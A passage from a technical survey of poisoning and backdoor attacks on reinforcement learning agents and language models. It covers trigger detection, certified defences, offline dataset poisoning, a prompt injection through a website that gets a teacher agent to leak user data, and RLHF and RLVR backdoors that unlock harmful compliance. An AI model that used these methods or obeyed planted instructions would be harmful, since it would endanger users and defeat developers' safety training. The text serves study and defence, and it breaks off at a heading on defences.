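This can make an attack impossible. In the earlier matching game, the learner earns 1 for matching the peer's $a$ or $b$ and $r$ for sitting out. If the peer plays $a$ with probability $p$, the learner can earn the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ on average by matching. That is never less than 0.5, so the attacker can make sitting out best by a margin $\epsilon$ only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$. When $r$ is 0.6 and the margin is 0.05, a peer that normally always plays $a$ has to play $b$ at least 45% of the time. When $r$ is 0.4, no peer policy can make sitting out best. An attacker who could edit rewards would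 raise $r$ above 1 instead.

Mohammadi and colleagues look for the peer policy that departs least from its normal behaviour while making the target policy best by a margin of $\epsilon$. As in the attacks by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker only has to compare the target with its neighbours, provided the learner keeps visiting every state. The problem is still hard because the peer's policy, like poisoned transitions, affects how much time the learner spends in each state. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game in which an attack exists only if some assignment makes the formula true, and finding such an assignment is a standard hard problem. The attacker can solve the problem efficiently if the peer's actions don't affect which state comes next and the learner keeps visiting every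 state.

For the general case, they propose a search that alternates between two steps. It treats the time spent in each state as fixed and solves the resulting convex problem, allowing only a small change to the peer's policy, and then recalculates the times. They tested it on a navigation task and on a warehouse where the learner orders stock and the attacker controls demand. The search found attacks that changed the peer's policy less overall than those found by simpler methods, but in the warehouse it became unstable when allowed large changes at each step. Attacks also required larger overall changes, and sometimes were not found, when the learner was less precise or the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time.

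The hardness result does not apply directly to SCAB, because SCAB's attacker needs only an occasional response and can reward it later. Suppose sitting out earns 0.4 and the players repeat the game. In odd rounds, the peer chooses its action by coin toss. In even rounds, it plays $a$ if the learner sat out the previous round, and otherwise tosses a coin again. A learner that sits out in odd rounds and plays $a$ in even ones earns 1.4 every two rounds, while one that never sits out earns 1 on average. The peer can therefore make this learner sit out in half the rounds, though not in all of them.

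### Finding the trigger by provoking the agent

A person checking a downloaded agent for a backdoor does not know which movements trigger it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a second agent to make the suspect lose. The method relies on the fact that a BackdooRL victim keeps losing reward for many steps after the trigger, even if its opponent does nothing. The probing agent acts for 10 steps against two-legged robots or 40 against four-legged ones, then stays idle for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's reward. The probing agent earns a large bonus if a two-legged suspect falls, or if a four-legged suspect's loss of reward is far outside the range measured in 500 games against an idle opponent.

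The starting position affects whether a trigger works, so Guo and colleagues repeat the search with different random seeds and flag the suspect agent as backdoored if any run finds a trigger. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of runs found a trigger for four-legged robots and 36.6% for two-legged ones. If runs are independent, 25 runs with an 11.6% success rate have a 95% chance of at least one success. With enough runs, the method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game. The movements it found often differed from the attacker's trigger but had much the same effect.

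Guo and colleagues repair the agent by taking recorded games in which it failed, searching for better actions at each step, and retraining it on the corrected games mixed with ordinary ones. The agent therefore sees the trigger together with a good response, which it cannot get from further training on ordinary games. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents given the extra training that Wang and colleagues tried.

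The method needs a copy of the environment, including the suspect agent's rewards, and repairing the agent also requires changing its network. The method assumes that a triggered agent fails quickly. Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows this and makes the losing policy fail more slowly until the search no longer detects the backdoor. This reduced the backdoor's effect by more than 19.6%, and in three of the four games the agent did almost as well as a clean one. The agent also took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which gives a human operator more time to step in.

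*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the probing agent with a tree search, which tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and scores each by how much reward the suspect agent loses. At each step, the search picks a new move either at random or close to the best move so far. With a limit of 1,000 episodes per run, it found triggers in 99.7% of runs for two-legged robots and 94.6% for four-legged ones, compared with about 60% for PolicyCleanse on both. Random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse on the four-legged robots, at 59%. In a simulated mobile network with a backdoor that rarely responded to its trigger, the tree search's success rate fell to 73.5%, compared with 12.1% for PolicyCleanse.

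The same method can protect an agent without retraining it. When the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the program simulates 500 short futures and replaces the agent's next action with the best one found. In the two-legged race, this raised the win rate against the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% after repair by PolicyCleanse. A clean agent won 47.0% of the time, so part of the gain probably comes from the planning itself. PolicyCleanse did better in the four-legged race, winning 40.3% of the time compared with 31.3% for this method. The protection covers only triggers that the search has found, and it needs a simulator that can run while the agent acts.

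Both methods rely on detecting a lasting loss of reward, which SCAB may not cause. Its victim returns to normal play after four steps, and the loss may be too small to stand out in games where standing still briefly has little effect on reward. Liu and colleagues tested only further training as a defence against SCAB.

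## Hidden triggers in offline datasets and demonstrations

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and SCAB all require the attacker to train the victim, edit its memory or play against it. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset doesn't need to do any of these. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) plants backdoors this way in agents trained by offline reinforcement learning. The attacker alters part of a dataset and posts it online for developers to download. The attacker has no access to the environment and doesn't know which algorithm the developers will use.

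### Learning which actions are bad

The attacker wants the agent to act badly when the trigger appears, so the poisoned records have to contain bad actions. If the attacker only adds the trigger to a record of a good action and lowers its reward, the agent learns to avoid that action but may choose another that is nearly as good. Copying the lowest-reward actions in the dataset is also unreliable, because a reasonably competent policy usually collected the data, and even its worst actions may do little harm.

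The Baffle attacker trains a policy to fail by running an ordinary offline algorithm on the clean dataset with the objective reversed, so that the policy minimises its total reward. This works better offline than online because an offline dataset already contains states from all stages of the task. An online learner with the same objective would make a walking robot fall over at the start of every episode and would never learn how to fail halfway through. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best normal agent scored 3,559 and the failing one 252.

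The attacker then picks records at random and rewrites each one:

$$(s,\ a,\ r)\ \rightarrow\ (s+\delta,\ a_w,\ r_h).$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger, $a_w$ is the action the failing policy would take in state $s$, and $r_h$ is a high reward. Gong and colleagues set $r_h$ higher than 75% of the rewards in the clean data, because many extremely high rewards would look suspicious. For robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. For a simulated car, it is a white 4×4-pixel patch in the corner of a 48×48 image.

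### What the trigger does

Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the records for three robot tasks and one driving task, and trained nine offline algorithms on each dataset. Without the trigger, the agents performed on average 3.4% worse than agents trained on clean data. The researchers then showed the trigger once per episode for 20 consecutive steps, or 2% of a robot's 1,000-step run.

Losses are measured on a scale where the failing policy scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1. On Hopper, for example, behaviour cloning's score fell from 3,544 to 699, or from 0.995 to 0.135 on this scale, a loss of 86%. The table shows averages over the nine algorithms.

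| Task | Loss, trigger for 20 steps in a row | Loss, trigger on about 20 separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Twenty bad actions in a row do more damage than twenty isolated ones, probably because a robot can often recover from a single mistake.

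Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms is immune. The evidence is weaker for driving, because five of the nine agents could hardly drive even without the trigger. Those five scored below 50, while the best clean agent scored 440. The other four lost between 9% (IQL) and 54% (BCQ) of their score. IQL lost 59% on Half-Cheetah, so it was not resistant in general.

A developer might fine-tune a downloaded agent on trusted data before using it. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned agents on the clean records that the poisoned records had replaced, for a tenth as long as the original training run. The agents' return under the trigger changed by only 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% on the four tasks. As with BackdooRL, the clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

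Two methods for detecting poisoned records, activation clustering and a spectral method, also performed poorly. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.07 on Half-Cheetah to 0.34 on driving, but the scores varied widely between agents. In the driving task, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean images perfectly for an agent trained with CQL and almost perfectly for one trained with IQL (0.94), but scored 0 with three other algorithms. A developer who trained several agents on the same dataset might therefore notice the poison. Neural Cleanse flagged only two of the 36 poisoned agents. As in the tests on TrojDRL, it works poorly when the trigger doesn't always produce the same action, and the bad action in Baffle depends on the state.

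### Policies that vote

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated amount of poisoning cannot change a stated outcome. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, designed the first one for offline reinforcement learning in general. COPA has three steps:

1. Compute a fixed number, called a hash, from the contents of each trajectory (a recorded episode), and use it to assign the trajectory to one of, say, 50 parts.
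2. Train a separate policy on each part.
3. In each state, let all the policies vote and take the action with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the trajectory, so altering one trajectory doesn't move any others. An attacker who adds or removes a trajectory affects one part of the data and can change at most one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one is removed from one part and the new one may be assigned to another.

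Suppose 32 of the 50 policies vote to brake, 14 to coast and 4 to accelerate. The most damaging thing an attacker can do with one policy is to switch its vote from braking to coasting, which reduces the lead of 18 votes by 2. After nine such switches the vote is 23 to 23, and if the tie-breaking rule favours braking, the car still brakes. A tenth switch makes it 22 to 24. In general, the action $a$ with the most votes is safe against

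$$\overline K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{b \ne a}\big(n_b + \mathbb{1}[b < a]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $n_a$ is the number of votes for $a$ and $\mathbb{1}[b<a]$ is 1 if action $b$ would win a tie against $a$. Here that is $(32-14)/2 = 9$, which covers nine added trajectories or four replaced ones.

The proof holds whatever the false trajectories contain, since it assumes a poisoned policy can vote for anything. It also holds in states where a trigger is visible, so it covers backdoors. The number of policies limits how many changes the guarantee can cover. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies is safe against at most 25 changes, and using more policies leaves each with less training data.

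An attacker can most easily reverse a decision when the vote is close. Wu and colleagues give an example with six policies and two actions, in which the vote in the current state is 3 to 3 and a single changed policy would reverse the decision. In many tasks the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, so COPA can also count the votes from recent steps. Over the last seven steps, the example has 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other. An attacker who controls one policy can switch at most seven votes, so two changed policies leave the vote no closer than 22 to 20, and reversing it takes a third.

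A further version chooses the number of steps that gives the largest average lead. In the example, it tolerates only one change, because an attacker who controls two policies can make the latest step appear to have the clearest vote. In tests, counting several steps helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where the same action is often right for a long time. It often did worse than counting one step in Breakout and in a driving task, where the right action changes quickly.

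COPA guarantees a minimum total reward under an attack of a given size, which can't be determined just from knowing which individual actions are safe. It first lists the actions that the attack could cause in each state. In the braking example, an attacker needs 10 changes to cause coasting and 15 to cause acceleration. COPA then follows every path that results and takes the lowest total reward as the guarantee. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and the method requires an environment without randomness.

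### Certification by adding noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by using differential privacy. This technique was developed to prevent a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its data. The trainer adds random noise to every update, so no single record has much influence on the result. If $\mathcal M$ is the training method, and the datasets $D$ and $\tilde D$ differ by at most $r$ changes, then

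$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(\tilde D) \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible policies. The inequality also holds with the datasets swapped. The number $\epsilon$ grows with $r$ and shrinks as the trainer adds more noise, and $\delta$ is a small constant.

Suppose that, because of the random noise, training has an 80% chance of producing a policy that brakes in a certain state and a 10% chance of producing one that coasts. If $\delta$ is negligible, poisoning can reduce the chance of braking to no less than $0.8e^{-\epsilon}$ and raise the chance of coasting to no more than $0.1e^{\epsilon}$. Braking therefore remains the most likely choice as long as $e^{2\epsilon} < 8$, or $\epsilon < 1.04$.

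The same reasoning protects the total reward. If it always lies between 0 and $b$, and $J$ is its expected value, then

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - b\delta\big),$$

where $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the policies trained on the clean and poisoned data. With a negligible $\delta$, the reward cannot fall by more than half while $\epsilon$ is below 0.69. This bound also works in random environments and with continuous actions such as steering angles, where COPA's does not. Liu and colleagues have to estimate the probabilities and rewards by training 50 policies, so their guarantees hold with high probability instead of with certainty.

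The defence is "multi-level" because the trainer can limit the influence of either whole trajectories or single records. The table gives the average number of changes that an agent's actions tolerated when it was trained with DQN and a variant of differential privacy that gives tighter bounds. Liu and colleagues also ran COPA, with the training data split into 50 parts and votes taken from one step.

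| Game | Training | Average reward | Trajectories tolerated | Single records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | no noise, no guarantee | 20.1 | n/a | n/a |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | n/a |
| Freeway | noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway | noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Breakout | no noise, no guarantee | 385.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | n/a |
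| Breakout | noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |

When the two methods earned similar rewards, the noise method tolerated nearly six times as many changed trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only about 15% more in Breakout. Adding more noise strengthened the guarantee but made the agent perform worse.

Liu and colleagues also report a much larger advantage in Freeway, where their method guarantees at least half the reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Their dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the COPA figure can't be a share of that dataset. COPA's search also covered only the first 400 steps of a 2,000-step game, so the averages in the table are a fairer comparison.

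Neither defence would have a guarantee against Baffle at a poisoning rate of 10%. The Half-Cheetah dataset has a million records from runs of 1,000 steps, so poisoning a random tenth puts about 100 false records in every trajectory. COPA with 50 policies covers at most 25 changed trajectories. The noise method tolerates about 146 changed records in Freeway, far fewer than the 100,000 poisoned in Half-Cheetah. These guarantees are better suited to a dataset with many contributors, a few of them malicious, than to one the attacker publishes.

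### Demonstrations with correct actions

Baffle worked even on behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, because the attack's false records contained bad actions. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* tests an attacker who leaves the actions unchanged and adds a patch to the image in frames where the demonstrator already took the target action. This is a clean-label attack, meaning that every recorded action is the one the demonstrator took. Someone checking whether the actions suit the images would find no mistake and would have to notice the patch itself.

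The task was a car-racing game with 96×96-pixel images and five actions, and a trained agent supplied the demonstrations. The attacker put a red 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of 5% of the frames in which the agent accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. A policy trained on this data accelerated in 96% of frames that contained the patch, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy earned an average reward of 839, compared with 841 for the clean policy. A patch of random grey noise, which is harder to see, worked 80% of the time.

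Poisoning more frames hardly improved the attack, and the reward dropped sharply once the attacker marked more than 70–80% of the acceleration frames. If all of them have the patch, the training data contains no example of accelerating without it.

Pressing the accelerator on a straight road does no harm, so an attacker who can show the patch only a limited number of times has to choose when. The study uses the entropy of the policy's output, which measures how undecided the policy is:

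$$\mathcal H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

When the entropy is close to zero, the policy gives almost all the probability to one action. If that action isn't accelerating, as in a sharp bend, forcing the car to accelerate is likely to send it off the road, into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy's errors build up. The attacker showed the patch only when the entropy was below 0.005, meaning that the policy gave one action a probability above 99.9%.

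With 100 uses of the red patch per run, random timing reduced the average reward from 833 to 795, while entropy timing reduced it to −4,732. The standard error of the last figure was 1,179, so the damage varied greatly between runs. With the noise patch, random timing reduced the reward from 858 to 842, and entropy timing reduced it to 577. The attacker doesn't need the network's parameters, but it has to see the policy's action probabilities at every step and alter the camera image in time. The experiments cover a single simulated game.

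### Everyday objects as triggers for robot arms

An object in the workspace can act as a trigger without anyone altering a camera feed. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested this on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. In one task the arm sorted grey and black screws into two containers, and in the other it put items from a table onto a tray. The arms learned both tasks from demonstrations people recorded by remote control.

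The attacker places an ordinary workshop object near the edge of the camera's view in some of the demonstrations. The attacker also changes the part of the movement where the arm lifts a particular item, so that the arm drops it, and leaves the rest of the demonstration unchanged. The altered movement has to stay within the robot's limits on speed, force and joint position, or the controller will stop it. Safety filters that enforce such limits therefore accept the movement, because they check whether a motion is physically safe and dropping a screw is physically safe.

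Zhang and colleagues altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total. Each figure in the table is out of ten runs.

| Task | Arm | Task completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting screws | FANUC | 8 | 9 |
| Sorting screws | xArm | 10 | 10 |
| Filling the tray | FANUC | 10 | 9 |
| Filling the tray | xArm | 9 | 8 |

The attack clearly works, but ten runs are too few to estimate its success rates precisely. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The results also don't include a policy trained on clean demonstrations, so they don't show how much the poisoning reduced ordinary performance.

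Zhang and colleagues' defence cleans the image before the policy sees it. It uses clean demonstrations to mark the parts of the scene that matter for the task, checks whether the policy attends to anything outside them, and removes any suspicious area from the image. In five sorting runs with the trigger present, the arm completed the task every time, though the researchers also counted one successful attack. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless the arm recovered from a drop or the counts come from separate runs. Fine-tuning on clean data left the attack working in three or four runs out of five, and the arm never completed the task.

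Cleaning the images barely slowed the robot. With cleaning, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes instead of 32 on a small onboard computer, and 32 instead of 31 on a desktop graphics card. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on the item or the arm, where the defence does not alter the image. A moving trigger might often be hidden from the camera, though, which would make the attack less reliable.

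### A compromised website that teaches the student

People can't record enough demonstrations for agents that browse the web or operate business software, so developers often have a strong language model (the teacher) do tasks and save what it does. They then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on these records. This is a form of behaviour cloning in which the observations are web pages and tool outputs and the actions are clicks and commands.

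*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can poison these records without touching the dataset. The attacker controls a website or tool that the teacher uses and hides an instruction in it where software reads it but people don't see it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material a language model reads. If the teacher follows the instruction, it sends the user's private information to the attacker's server, and the developer's own software records this as a demonstration. The paper calls this method environment poisoning. It works through what the teacher reads, unlike the attacks on rewards and transitions that share the name.

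They tested the method on τ-Bench, where the agent serves retail customers by calling software tools, and WebArena, where it completes tasks on websites. In WebArena, the teacher's records also had to pass two automatic checks, in which other language models described the goal of each record and scored how well the actions served it. Poisoned records made up 5% of the final τ-Bench dataset (200 records) and 2.3% of the WebArena one (1,242).

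At test time, the researchers showed the student the same hidden instruction. In WebArena, the student leaked the information in 91.65% of tasks, compared with 41% before fine-tuning. In τ-Bench, it did so in every task, compared with 17% before. Fine-tuning also raised the student's task success rate on τ-Bench from 23% to 44%, so a developer would have good reason to use the student.

In this test the trigger was the injected instruction, so the poisoning made the student much more likely to obey an attack that already worked some of the time. Boisvert and colleagues instead planted a harmless-looking trigger by having the attacker supply part of the dataset directly. That backdoor had a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned records out of about 4,000 had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1%, but 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, the attack needed at least 225 records to have any effect.

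Four language models built to detect harmful content screened the records from the compromised websites and tools. The best result was on WebArena, where one detector caught 69% of the poisoned records and flagged no clean ones, but nearly 400 poisoned records remained, above the threshold of 225. On τ-Bench, the most sensitive detector caught 21% of the poisoned records but also flagged half the clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that filtering would not stop the attack, though they inferred this from the thresholds for the direct attack and did not retrain a student on the filtered data. The attack also needs a teacher that obeys hidden instructions, so one that usually ignored them would record fewer poisoned demonstrations.

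Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor either. After Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean records, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. A detector that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in a model's weights flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean τ-Bench tasks and all the clean WebArena tasks.

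They also trained a poisoned τ-Bench student on 200 clean tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, using an unpoisoned reward that depended only on completing the task. After three rounds, its success rate had risen from 35% to 45%, while the attack still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. The trigger never appeared in these tasks. Even if it had, a student that leaked the customer's details and then completed the task would have earned the full reward.

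## Poisoning the reinforcement learning of language models

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning, then teaches it to imitate good responses to prompts. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, with the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and a reward that scores the response. An attacker's options depend on where that reward comes from.

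### Two sources of reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y^+$ is the response people preferred and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The PPO algorithm then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that preferred responses become more likely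 relative to rejected ones.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response. It compares the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, for example, or runs tests on a piece of code. Developers often use the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

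If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the responses with positive advantages more likely. The same advantage applies to every word of a response, including words that have nothing to do with the answer.

### False preference labels

In RLHF, an attacker can be one of the annotators who compare responses. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger to each, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies with any of them when the trigger is present.

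They simulated this with a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safe response above the harmful one, and whether PPO passed the backdoor on to the language model.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in final model |
|---|---|---|---|
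| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | no |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | no |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | no |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | yes |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so it preferred the harmful response more often than not. Backdooring the final language model took ten times as much poisoned data, or 5%. The attacker doesn't write or label the responses during reinforcement learning, so the poisoned reward model can reinforce a harmful response only if the language model produces one. More poisoned prompts give the language model more chances to do so. Running PPO for two passes through the data instead of one lowered the threshold to 3%, and so did poisoning prompts on a single topic, though that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

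Rando and Tramèr thought that a 5% poisoning rate might be impractical for a real attacker, and concluded that RLHF was surprisingly robust. They also pointed out that a developer cannot find the poisoned examples by searching for harmful prompts, because training a model to refuse also requires many such prompts.

A preference attack can have a subtler aim than producing harmful answers. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes RankPoison, which makes a model write longer answers to questions of a certain common form, making it more expensive to run. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 70% of such questions and 54% of others.

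### Poison in more than one stage

Fine-tuning data and preference data often come from different outside sources, so an attacker might be able to poison both. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first poisoned only the fine-tuning data, replacing refusals of harmful requests with compliant answers whenever the trigger was present. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. DPO or PPO on clean data afterwards cut this rate to almost zero.

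A small amount of poison in the preference data brought the backdoor back, so it had not disappeared. The next table gives results for the smallest model when DPO follows fine-tuning.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare a DPO-only attack, which poisons 1.5% of the preference data, with a split attack, which poisons 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data. They treat these as equal amounts of poison, but the datasets differ in size, and 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 22 records. If the preference data had the same 42,500 pairs as in Rando and Tramèr's study, the split attack used about 450 false records and the DPO-only attack about 640, so splitting the poison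 helps the attacker more than the percentages suggest.

PPO was harder to poison. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data or poisoning the fine-tuning data had almost no effect on its own. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rando and Tramèr had earlier found that 5% was enough, but in their main experiments they also used the poisoned comparisons for fine-tuning, so both stages contained poison. They report that the attack also works after clean fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues did not find this, possibly because their fine-tuning data contained many refusals.

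Adding a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO mostly suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO.

A model can also learn a preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs with 10% poisoned pairs, in which the attacker's response expressed a negative view of AI. After training, two models preferred the attacker's response in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%, but the attack's success rate on new prompts stayed limited. One possible reason is that DPO compares two responses and doesn't directly make either one likely. Suppose a model writes the attacker's response once in a million tries and the other response once in a thousand. If training swaps the two probabilities, the preference reverses, but the model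 still writes the attacker's response only once in a thousand tries.

### How many labels an attacker must flip

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. They study DPO for log-linear policies, in which a list of parameters $\theta$ weights fixed features of each response. For comparison $i$, let $o_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which response people preferred, $\Delta\psi_i$ the difference between the two responses' features, and $m_i$ how much more the policy favours the first response than a reference policy does. The comparison's loss is $-\log\sigma(o_i\beta m_i)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. Its gradient, which tells the learner how to change $\theta$, is

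$$-\big(1-\sigma(o_i\beta m_i)\big)\,o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i \ \text{ before the flip and }\ \sigma(o_i\beta m_i)\,o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i \ \text{ after it.}$$

The difference is $o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. Each flip therefore pushes the learner by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and the attacker can calculate both before training starts.

To make the learner adopt parameters $\theta^\dagger$, the attacker computes the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the clean loss at that point and looks for flips whose pushes add up to $-g^\dagger$. The features have length at most 1, so no push is longer than $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least

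$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 10, that is 50. Enough flips may still not exist, since the available pushes may all point in the wrong directions. Yang and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard in general, but they also give simple tests that can rule one out. For example, if the pushes are the columns of a matrix $V$ with largest singular value $\|V\|_2$, no attack with $K$ flips can reach the target exactly when $\|g^\dagger\|_2 > \sqrt K\,\|V\|_2$. The features decide whether an attack is possible, as they do in linear bandits.

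In a test with 50 real comparisons and a target that seven flips could reach, both their search methods found exactly those seven. Because they built the target from a known attack, the test shows that the methods can find an attack, but not how often one exists. For neural networks, the push generally depends on the current parameters, so the attacker can't calculate it in advance in the same way.

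### A backdoor with an honest checker

Training with verifiable rewards has no preference labels to falsify, so Sanderson and colleagues consider GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning when a trusted party runs the training. But the prompts can still come from outside, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned prompts are enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds records with correct reference answers to a public training set and does not tamper with the checking program.

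Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary maths, science or coding question with a harmful request. The instructions in the prompt lead the model either to handle both or to refuse and stop. A refusal contains no answer to the question, so the checker correctly gives it no reward. A response that complies with the harmful request and then answers the question correctly earns the full reward, because the checker evaluates only that answer. GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the harmful part.

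The attack works because safety training makes harmful responses rare but doesn't eliminate them. With eight samples per prompt, a model that usually refuses may still comply once or twice, and those responses receive a large advantage. If it refused all eight times, every reward would be the same and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues tried candidate prompts on other open models and kept the 200 with the most variable results. Without this selection, the attack's success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 64.5% to 47.8%.

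They added the 200 prompts to training sets of 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding problems, so the poisoning rate was 1.5% to 2.4%. All the figures in the table are attack success rates with the trigger present.

| Model | Before training | After clean maths training | Poisoned, maths | Poisoned, science | Poisoned, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
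| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The 15 poisoned runs average 69%, compared with 14% before training. These results do not support the 73% given in the paper's abstract. The attackers chose their prompts using Llama 3 models, so the Qwen and Mistral results are better evidence than the Llama result that the attack works on a model the attacker has never seen.

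Poisoning hardly affected ordinary performance. On maths, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.0 after poisoned training and 64.7 after clean training. Without the trigger, safety scores were also within about a point of those after clean training. 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share.

The responses look more harmful on some measures than on others. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, one automatic judge classified 59% of the poisoned Qwen2.5-7B's responses as successful attacks, compared with 18% for the unpoisoned model given the same trigger. On StrongREJECT, a third benchmark, the poisoned model's harmfulness score was 30.5 and the unpoisoned model's was 8.8. Both increases are large, but the lower StrongREJECT score suggests that the headline rates partly reflect a lenient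 judge.

The attack also worked on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Its success rate was 84% after maths training. Longer reasoning did not weaken the attack, which succeeded 83% of the time for the shortest responses and 87% for the longest.

### Defences against the verifiable-reward backdoor

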